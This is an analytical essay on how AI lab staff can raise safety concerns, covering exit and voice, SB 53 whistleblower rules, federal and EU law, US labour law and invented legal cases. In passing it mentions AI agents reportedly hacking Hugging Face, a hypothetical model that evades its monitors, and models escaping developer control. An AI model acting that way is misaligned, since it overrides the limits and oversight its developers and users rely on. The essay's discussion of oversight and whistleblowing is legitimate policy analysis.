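Hirschman later wrote that exit and voice strengthened each other in East Germany in 1989, when people began leaving in large numbers through Hungary and those who stayed took to the streets. His original theory had held that exit mostly weakened voice. Which effect is stronger at a lab depends on who leaves and how. One researcher's public resignation can encourage sympathetic colleagues to speak up. But if those colleagues then leave one by one without explaining why, as Daniel Kokotajlo described at OpenAI in 2024, fewer people remain to speak up.

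Critics who stay can also lose their influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in the government, where colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance. He noticed that such officials can always find a reason to stay, because the worse the policy gets, the more important it seems to have a critic inside. Safety researchers can fall into the same reasoning and stay whatever the company does, because each new danger seems to make their presence more valuable.

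One option, suggested by Jason, is for employees to state in advance what would make them quit. This helps them even if they never quit, because it gives managers a reason to avoid those conditions, but only if the managers want to keep them. Junior employees are easier to replace, so they would do better to make the commitment jointly.

An employee who stays quiet at first can organize later, and one who organizes can still resign, but one who has publicly resigned will struggle to get back in. That favours leaving last, although some choices may become less effective over time. Automated research would weaken any threat to stop work or resign, while a former employee could still testify about what happened at the company.

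## Protection against retaliation and where it stops

Most US employers can dismiss people for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. As of December 2026, whistleblower laws mainly protect reports to a manager or the authorities, and labour law mainly protects joint action over pay and working conditions, so a public petition about human extinction doesn't fit very well under either.

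### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law that deals most directly with AI staff. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model or have started a training run of that size. In January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify, but Anthropic and Google have almost certainly qualified since.

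An older California statute already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law. SB 53 extends protection to some employees who warn of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. SB 53 does not protect third-party evaluators or contractors, although contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill.

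The danger must also be catastrophic, which the text passed by the California Legislature defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so they can be wrong and still be protected. But it is hard to estimate how many people a new kind of accident might kill, and LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage reports.

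Breaches of SB 53's transparency rules are easier to report. Companies must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee who knows that such a company skipped a promised test can report it without showing that the model could kill 50 people.

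Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists, the public and outside evaluators are not on the list, and members of Congress may not count as a federal authority. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who made a report, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

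An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, so the threat of damages and bad publicity probably matters more.

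Even a successful lawsuit may leave the company's conduct unchanged. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 therefore makes it less risky for employees to give advice but does not require companies to follow it. For example, months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

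### Federal bills

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people working on AI who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest current proposal. They note that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors.

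Congress does not appear to have enacted either version. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a defence bill passed by the House with one from a Senate committee. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A letter to the Senate that month from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates of regulation said that whistleblower protections deserved attention but left them out of its minimum demands.

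A federal law could leave staff with less protection than they have now. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. If it overrode SB 53 without replacing the whistleblower rules, Californian safety staff would again be protected only when reporting violations of the law.

### Europe

From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive is broader than SB 53. It protects contractors as well as employees, and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. If a whistleblower shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm was unconnected to the report. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report or the public faces imminent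 danger.

Under the EU whistleblower directive, a report must concern a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A hidden incident would therefore qualify, but an employee's opinion that the company should slow down usually wouldn't. The directive also doesn't cover the many safety researchers who work in California or London. British law, however, protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, with no minimum number of victims.

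### Joint action under US labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together, whether or not they have a union. It covers "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection", and OnLabor (2023) reports that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) widened its interpretation of these words that year. Broadly, the employees must be trying to improve their own situation at work. A petition against searches of personal phones would probably qualify. A petition to slow AI development for humanity's sake might not, although its signatories could argue that they also want to protect their own lives and jobs.

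In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians for disloyalty. During a dispute over their contract, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. AI employees who criticize their company's models would therefore be safer if they tied the criticism to their own working conditions, such as pressure to approve tests they had no time to finish.

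Supervisors have no such protection. Congress excluded them in 1947, largely because employers wanted undivided loyalty from the people who run the workforce. A supervisor is someone who can, for example, hire, fire, discipline or direct others using independent judgment, so a senior researcher with no real authority over colleagues may still qualify as an employee. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to professors at Yeshiva University, because they effectively ran its academic affairs. By the same reasoning, safety staff who gained real control over releases might lose their labour rights.

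A company must bargain with a union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Decisions about what to build and when to release it generally fall outside this phrase, because courts have held that managers need freedom to make the basic decisions about a business. A company can agree to discuss its strategy, but the union cannot make this a condition of signing a contract.

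Strikes are risky as well. Since a 1938 Supreme Court ruling, employers have been able to permanently replace workers who strike over ordinary demands. Replaced strikers go on a list for rehiring when jobs open up. Workers who strike over an illegal act by the employer, such as firing an organizer, are entitled to their jobs back. Staff who keep working but refuse selected tasks generally have no protection, so the "research strikes" proposed at DeepMind in London would be riskier in California.

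The 2026 proposal that safety staff jointly pledge to resign had ruled out an ordinary union for several of these reasons. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, largely disagreed and persuaded the proposal's author that a union was possible. Other readers pointed out that union contracts can already require a good reason for dismissal, guarantee severance pay, help employees with visas, and let shares continue to vest during a strike. These terms would address many of the fears that keep AI employees quiet. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* argues that better job security would make employees readier to voice safety concerns even if safety never became the union's main aim. A union could therefore make it easier to criticize the pace of development even without the right to bargain over it.

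The rights are weaker in practice than in law. Andrias (2026), a Columbia labour law professor, writes in the May essay *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* that employers can delay recognizing a union for months or years, and that penalties for illegally firing organizers are "nearly nonexistent". The rules are also unstable. According to OnLabor, an appeals court in March 2026 rejected a 2023 NLRB rule that had made it easier to force a law-breaking employer to bargain, and there was talk of a two-member board overturning more precedents.

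### What the companies promise

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic's scaling policy of that year promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, out of seven companies, had published its full whistleblowing policy. That rating came before SB 53 required an internal channel. It also came before OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, which show that a good rating for publishing a policy guarantees little.

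A published policy lets outsiders check whether it covers contractors, who investigates complaints, and whether staff may talk to evaluators. But the company usually decides whether it has kept its promise. The 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would help most if it gave staff a right they could enforce in court or before an independent arbitrator. The White House accord that AI executives signed on September 29 gives staff no such right. It commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, but President Trump called the commitments only "morally binding" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). OpenAI dismissed the three researchers within days of signing the accord.

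### Four invented cases

Suppose a California lab rejects a job applicant because her résumé lists a fellowship in AI safety. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees, so they don't protect her. Labour law protects applicants rejected for union activity, but a fellowship is not union activity. California also restricts employers' control over their employees' politics, and a lawyer might try to argue that this also protects an applicant who had campaigned for AI regulation. Otherwise the rejection is probably legal, even if she can prove the reason for it.

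Suppose Lena, a safety researcher, runs a test that suggests a new model can evade its monitors. She tells her manager in writing, and two weeks later she stops being invited to launch meetings. If she is a covered employee and reasonably feared a catastrophe on SB 53's scale, her memo is a protected report. She must also show that losing the meetings was serious enough to count as retaliation. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the law as barring "adverse action", and California courts have generally required more than a minor slight. Lena could argue that she can't do her job without the meetings. But if she had told her manager only that the schedule was reckless, without describing a specific danger, SB 53 might not apply.

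Tom and 300 colleagues sign a public petition for slower development, and he then misses a promotion. SB 53 doesn't protect a public statement of opinion. Labour law might, if the petition also concerned working conditions and Tom is not a supervisor. He has one advantage over Maya and Lena: many others did the same thing, so their promotion rate can be compared with that of other colleagues. Suppose that 40 signatories were eligible for promotion and 4 were promoted, while 20% of equally qualified colleagues were. Signatories would have received half as many promotions as expected, but a result at least that bad would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The comparison would support Tom's case but not prove it, and only the company has the figures.

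Omar sends confidential test results to an outside evaluator because he believes a model is dangerous, and the company fires him. SB 53 does not protect this disclosure, even if he is right, because the evaluator is not on the law's list of recipients. It could have protected him for sending the same results to the attorney general. If he did both, he could argue that the report to the attorney general contributed to his dismissal, and the company would have to prove that it would have fired him for the other disclosure alone. The easiest proof would be that it had fired other people who leaked to evaluators without reporting anything to the authorities.

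Omar's case resembles those of Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, though they deny sharing anything they weren't allowed to share. Their denial might persuade the public, but an employer doesn't usually need a fair reason to dismiss someone. To win in court, Korbak and Balesni would probably also need to show that they were dismissed because of a protected report or protected joint action.

### Why exclusion and screening are hardest to prove

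An employee who is fired at least knows that it happened and when. Even so, Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister in retaliation for opposing its "adult mode". An employee left out of a meeting may not know that it took place. If they find out, a manager can say that the group was too large or that the project was secret, and either may be true. The harm from being excluded is also hard to value in money. A court could in theory order the company to readmit Lena to the meetings, but the model might be on sale before the judge considered the case.

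Rejected applicants have even less evidence. They don't know who got the job or what the interviewers wrote, and they generally can't get the company's records through a court without first having a plausible legal claim. Researchers have detected other kinds of hiring discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ in one detail. They would need more than 400 applications of each kind to reliably detect that listing a safety fellowship cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 5%. The handful of labs hiring from this small field, where many people know one another, would notice the fake applications long before researchers had sent that many.

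Written records would make exclusion easier to prove. If a company's rules name the staff who must attend a launch review, failing to invite one of them is a breach that anyone can check. Interviewers could score candidates against published criteria and keep the scores for an outside auditor. A union contract could require the attendance rule and perhaps the scoring, and a company that wants its safety staff to trust it could adopt both without waiting for a union or a new law.
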